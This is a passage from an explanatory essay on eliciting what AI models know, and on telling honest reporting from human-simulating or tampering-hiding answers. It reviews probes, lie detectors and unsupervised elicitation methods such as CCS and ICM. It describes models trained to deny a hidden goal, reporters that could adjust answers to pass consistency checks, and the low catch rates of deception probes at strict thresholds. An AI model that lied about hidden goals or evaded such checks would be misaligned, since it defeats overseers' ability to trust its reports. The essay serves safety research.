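To outweigh this, the student would have to favour the direct translator by a factor of $2^{850}$ before seeing any labels. The problem is worse if each reporter can use the noise rate that fits it best. The direct translator's rate is then 2%, and encoding all the labels takes about 1,414 bits, compared with almost none for the human simulator, which predicts every label. Random errors in the labels would be harmless here because neither reporter could predict them, just as random errors did less damage than systematic ones when students learned from weak labels.

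Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the damage. The developer could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is clearly better, and could train an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken. The person would then leave out doubtful cases. Correct labels provided zero bits in this comparison, so leaving some out loses nothing. Leaving out 198 of the 200 errors would reduce the evidence against the direct translator to about 8.5 bits. Christiano and colleagues add that if 10,000 examples were enough to train the direct translator, training could tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000.

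But even perfect labels only remove the evidence. Christiano and colleagues therefore think the student's prior tendencies are a more fundamental obstacle than the label errors.

### Labels that an ordinary observer would get wrong

To favour the direct translator, the supervisor needs correctly labelled cases that would fool human observers. Each would count 4.2 bits in the translator's favour. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label what happened. If the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, the operator might exploit number 9 while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing.

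The student could respond by simulating a better observer who checks all 100. That reporter would match the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does, so the labels would again provide no evidence for one over the other. The simulating reporter would still fail if an AI system exploited something no person understands, such as an unfamiliar effect in the computer's transistors.

AI assistants could explain such effects to people, perhaps with help from debate, although judges in debates are sometimes misled too. Christiano and colleagues argue that even honest assistants might not be enough, because training a network may find patterns using much less computation than explaining them would take. They also consider letting people adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions. In the worst case, that model would contain nothing people recognised as a diamond.

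Laboratory measurements can provide labels that no person could have guessed, so a student trained on measured yields can't do well by predicting what the chemistry rater believes. But it could learn to predict the instrument's reading, which differs from the true yield if the instrument is faulty or somebody has tampered with it.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to make use of flawed labels by attaching a description of the evaluator to each training example. After training, they ask the model to answer for an ideal evaluator. In one experiment, a model had to judge whether a user's sum was correct. Rejecting a wrong sum always earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. If those values were evenly spread, both choices earned the same on average, so training without the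 descriptions did not favor rejecting wrong sums. With the descriptions, the model could learn to reject them when the evaluator was less suggestible.

When the description gave a suggestibility of zero, a value never used in training, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions. Three of the nine training runs did not reduce the problem. In a second experiment, which used deliberately biased political articles, the method raised a score for even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the model had scored 82.0% before training on those articles.

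The method worked on sums when some training examples rewarded the truth and the researchers could describe how each evaluator erred. A supervisor who has never heard of the transistor effect has no examples that reward the truth about it and can't describe how evaluators err about it. If that supervisor asks the model to satisfy an ideal evaluator, the model might say what people imagine such an evaluator would believe.

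### Would simplicity or speed favour the truth?

Limited computation explains why a supervisor may be unable to extract an answer that the data already determine. It doesn't solve the problem of the two reporters, because in the vault example the predictor has already done the computation and uses the result to predict the video. Training rewards the reporter for something other than reporting what the model knows, and with more computation the model might simulate people even better. Computation would help if one reporter were much simpler or faster than the other, since the developer could then make training prefer it.

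The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while the direct translator only has to identify where the predictor represents each fact that people ask about. If this made the translator 1,000 bits shorter than the simulator, a preference for simplicity would outweigh the 850 bits of evidence from the errors. But the translator may become longer as the predictor grows, whereas the simulator's length depends only on people. If the predictor represented the room atom by atom, the translator would need a complicated rule for what counts as a diamond. Language models have also learned a lot about human reasoning in pretraining, so simulating a person may take few additional bits.

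A preference for faster reporters rests on a similar idea. The direct translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached, whereas the simulator has to repeat a person's reasoning for each question. Christiano and colleagues object that this reasoning might take little computation, while finding an answer in a predictor with $10^{13}$ variables might take a lot. Training questions that require a lot of reasoning could restore the direct translator's advantage, but only if the predictor has solved them. Both reporters would probably fail on an encrypted message, for example. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether somebody could design a suitable set of questions.

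They also consider penalising a reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. This should favour the direct translator, because the predictor normally works out what happens to the diamond before the final picture. But the penalty can fail if a thief has tampered perfectly with the camera and might not go through with the theft. The predictor can then tell that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can tell whether the diamond will be there.

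One could also compare answers across many cases. Suppose that accessing part of the computer's memory looks harmless but makes tampering much more likely. Of the plans that do this, 49% involve tampering and 1% really protect the diamond, so the diamond appears safe about half the time. A person who doesn't know about the memory trick thinks tampering and real protection are equally unlikely, and would attribute about half of these cases to each. The human simulator therefore reports tampering in 25% of all the plans, real protection in another 25%, and almost never both, although if the two were independent, both would occur in about 6% of plans. The direct translator reports the true figures, which don't show this suspicious pattern.

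A reporter could learn to adjust its answers to pass such checks. Christiano and colleagues suspect that this would sometimes take less computation than direct translation, but they say the argument is far from conclusive.

These objections all concern the worst case. Each describes a situation in which a remedy would fail, without showing that the situation is likely. If they faced the problem in practice, Christiano and colleagues would train several reporters with different data and preferences, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. In 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of about 50% that a solution exists for the worst case.

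### Facts that models hold but don't state

The two reporters are hypothetical, but there is good evidence that real models hold facts they don't state. Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product manufacturers, musicians' record labels and book authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. They then compared ways of ranking the answers, including the probability that the model would write each one, the probability that it would call each one true, and a linear probe on its internal representations.

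The probe did best for every model and every type of question. Its average advantage over the best method based on output probabilities was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Asked to name the company that makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave a probability of 76% to "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58, and about 1% to "Volvo". When asked to check possible answers, Gemma rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" as equally likely to be true. The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", above all four wrong ones.

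On 9% of the questions, the models never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

These results show that a model's output can understate what it knows, but they don't show that the models were concealing anything. No known part of the models' training discouraged them from naming Volvo. The probe was also trained on questions with known answers, and a better way of asking the models might have closed some of the gap.

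More computation often fixes recall failures like these. Calderon and colleagues found that letting models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5% to 15% of the facts they didn't encode. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that giving models the first token of the correct answer recovered about 60% of the failures that reasoning could also fix and 27% to 34% of the others. Some of these recoveries are probably guesses, since the first token contains information about the answer.

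More reasoning can help a model find the manufacturer of a bus, but it won't make a human simulator report undetectable tampering, because the simulator would use the extra reasoning to work out what people believe.

### Reading a lie from a model's internals

Another approach is to bypass the reporter and use a probe to look for signs that the model believes its own statement is false. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, call such a statement a knowing falsehood, even if the model is mistaken and the statement is true. They count a model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it when a suspected incentive to say otherwise is absent, or if the model must have learned it to do well in training.

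Their training data consist of 163,016 conversations. In half of them, the model knowingly says something false. A reader can identify these falsehoods from the conversation, sometimes with the help of well-known facts. The same ambiguity therefore remains, because a probe could learn to detect either what the model believes to be false or what a reader would recognise as false.

Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore tested their probes on two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. One had learned the goal in special training, so its denial was a lie, while the other's was honest. With the reasoning removed, the conversations had the same structure, so a reader couldn't tell which denial was false. The best probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. If lies and honest denials are equally common, its verdict carries about 0.74 bits of information about whether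 a denial is a lie, while the text carries none. A probe can't add Shannon information beyond what is in the network's input and parameters, but the parameters differ between the two models and so can supply the information that the text lacks.

This is strong evidence that the probe learned more than how to imitate a reader, especially since earlier researchers had found probes ineffective in this setting. But the researchers knew the hidden goal because they had arranged the training, and nobody has comparable labels for facts that no person knows.

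A human simulator, a model that has learned to answer questions by predicting what people believe, might also escape detection, because its internal state may resemble an ordinary prediction more than a lie. A result from Hollinsworth and colleagues partly answers this worry. Their probes also detected falsehoods from widely used open models that misstate politically sensitive facts under pressure, which researchers hadn't taught to lie for the experiment. The probes don't aim to detect true statements that mislead.

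*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that a probe for deception depends on something consistent happening inside the model whenever it deceives. Otherwise, a probe that works on one kind of deception may not work on others. A detector that relies only on its own knowledge of the facts can catch a deceiver that makes a mistake, but that adds little to ordinary checking.

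A probe with high average performance can also miss many deceptions when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification scored 0.979 on AUROC, the chance that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one. With a threshold that allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the falsifications. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. The probe read the internals of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed records of Gemini's actions, so it measured what GLM-4.7-Flash could infer from Gemini's behaviour, not what Gemini believed.

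### Using consistency instead of labels

Unsupervised elicitation tries to avoid the supervisor's mistakes by using no labels at all. An early method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and three co-authors introduced in 2022, takes each statement twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". It trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that minimise

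$$\bigl(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second rewards confidence, so the probe can't output 50% each time.

Truth satisfies these conditions, but so does any other property that divides statements into two groups. For example, a probe has zero loss if it gives "yes" a probability of 1 when a statement mentions a reagent and 0 otherwise, with the reverse for "no". *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves this and shows in experiments that such methods find whichever feature is most prominent. A person's beliefs are usually consistent in this sense too, so the test gives no information for distinguishing the direct translator from the human simulator.

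Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a stronger condition called mutual predictability. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels $D$ with a high score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - I(D),$$

where $P$ is the pretrained model's probability for label $y_i$ on example $x_i$, $I(D)$ counts contradictions and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search begins with eight random labels, adds or changes one label at a time, repairs contradictions, and usually keeps changes that raise the score. The model then trains on the result.

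| Task | CCS | ICM | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Separating facts from common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | Not reported | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The reference labels for the third task came from individual human raters, while those for the other tasks were correct answers. The blog task is especially relevant because people were right only about 60% of the time. A model that imitated human judgements of the posts would have done no better, so on this task the method found something closer to the truth than to human judgement. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained with production-quality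 human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

ICM fails if nothing leads the model to favour the desired concept. In one test, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The task gave no indication of this, and ICM did no better than chance.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) interprets coherence as description length, with the pretrained model as the prior, so coherence can be measured in bits. Suppose that for 1,000 statements, the model assigns each true label a geometric average probability of 95% given the others, and each label based on popular belief 98%. The true labels then take about 74 bits to describe and the popular ones about 29, so the method would choose the popular labels even if the model could infer that they were wrong.

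*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about real applications where consistent, prominent human beliefs are mistaken. Its simpler methods recovered most of the benefit of correct labels with about 2,000 training examples, but fell further behind correct labels with about 30,000. This is probably because that many correct labels teach the model something new as well as eliciting what it already knows.

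### When something else is more prominent than truth

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, February 2026) tested these methods under less favourable conditions. It also tested easy-to-hard generalization, which means training a probe on simple labelled statements, such as claims about which of two numbers is larger, and then using it to judge harder material.

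The first test used data with a feature that was more prominent than truth. When the prompt for a mathematics problem included a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. Nearly every method sorted politicians' statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual correctness.

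The next difficulty was unbalanced training data. A supervisor looking for harmful computer commands will mostly have harmless examples. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless, no method that used them reached an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on comparing numbers scored 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 with one of 8 billion.

Finally, they mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would have been confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the opinions, but the methods were about equally confident in both. Their March summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, adds that one method classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

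Canavan and colleagues tried two improvements. The first was to combine many unsupervised probes, in case at least one tracked the truth. This avoided the confusion with political leaning but didn't work reliably elsewhere. The second was to train a probe on both the consistency condition and easy labelled examples, which were meant to rule out irrelevant features. This also helped only in some cases.

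The experiments didn't include methods that fine-tune the whole model, so the results don't rule out every form of unsupervised elicitation. They also didn't include models that deliberately interfere with elicitation. The failures could be measured because correct answers were available for the test sets. A supervisor who uses these methods because nobody knows the answers could get results that are just as confident and just as wrong, and have no way to notice.
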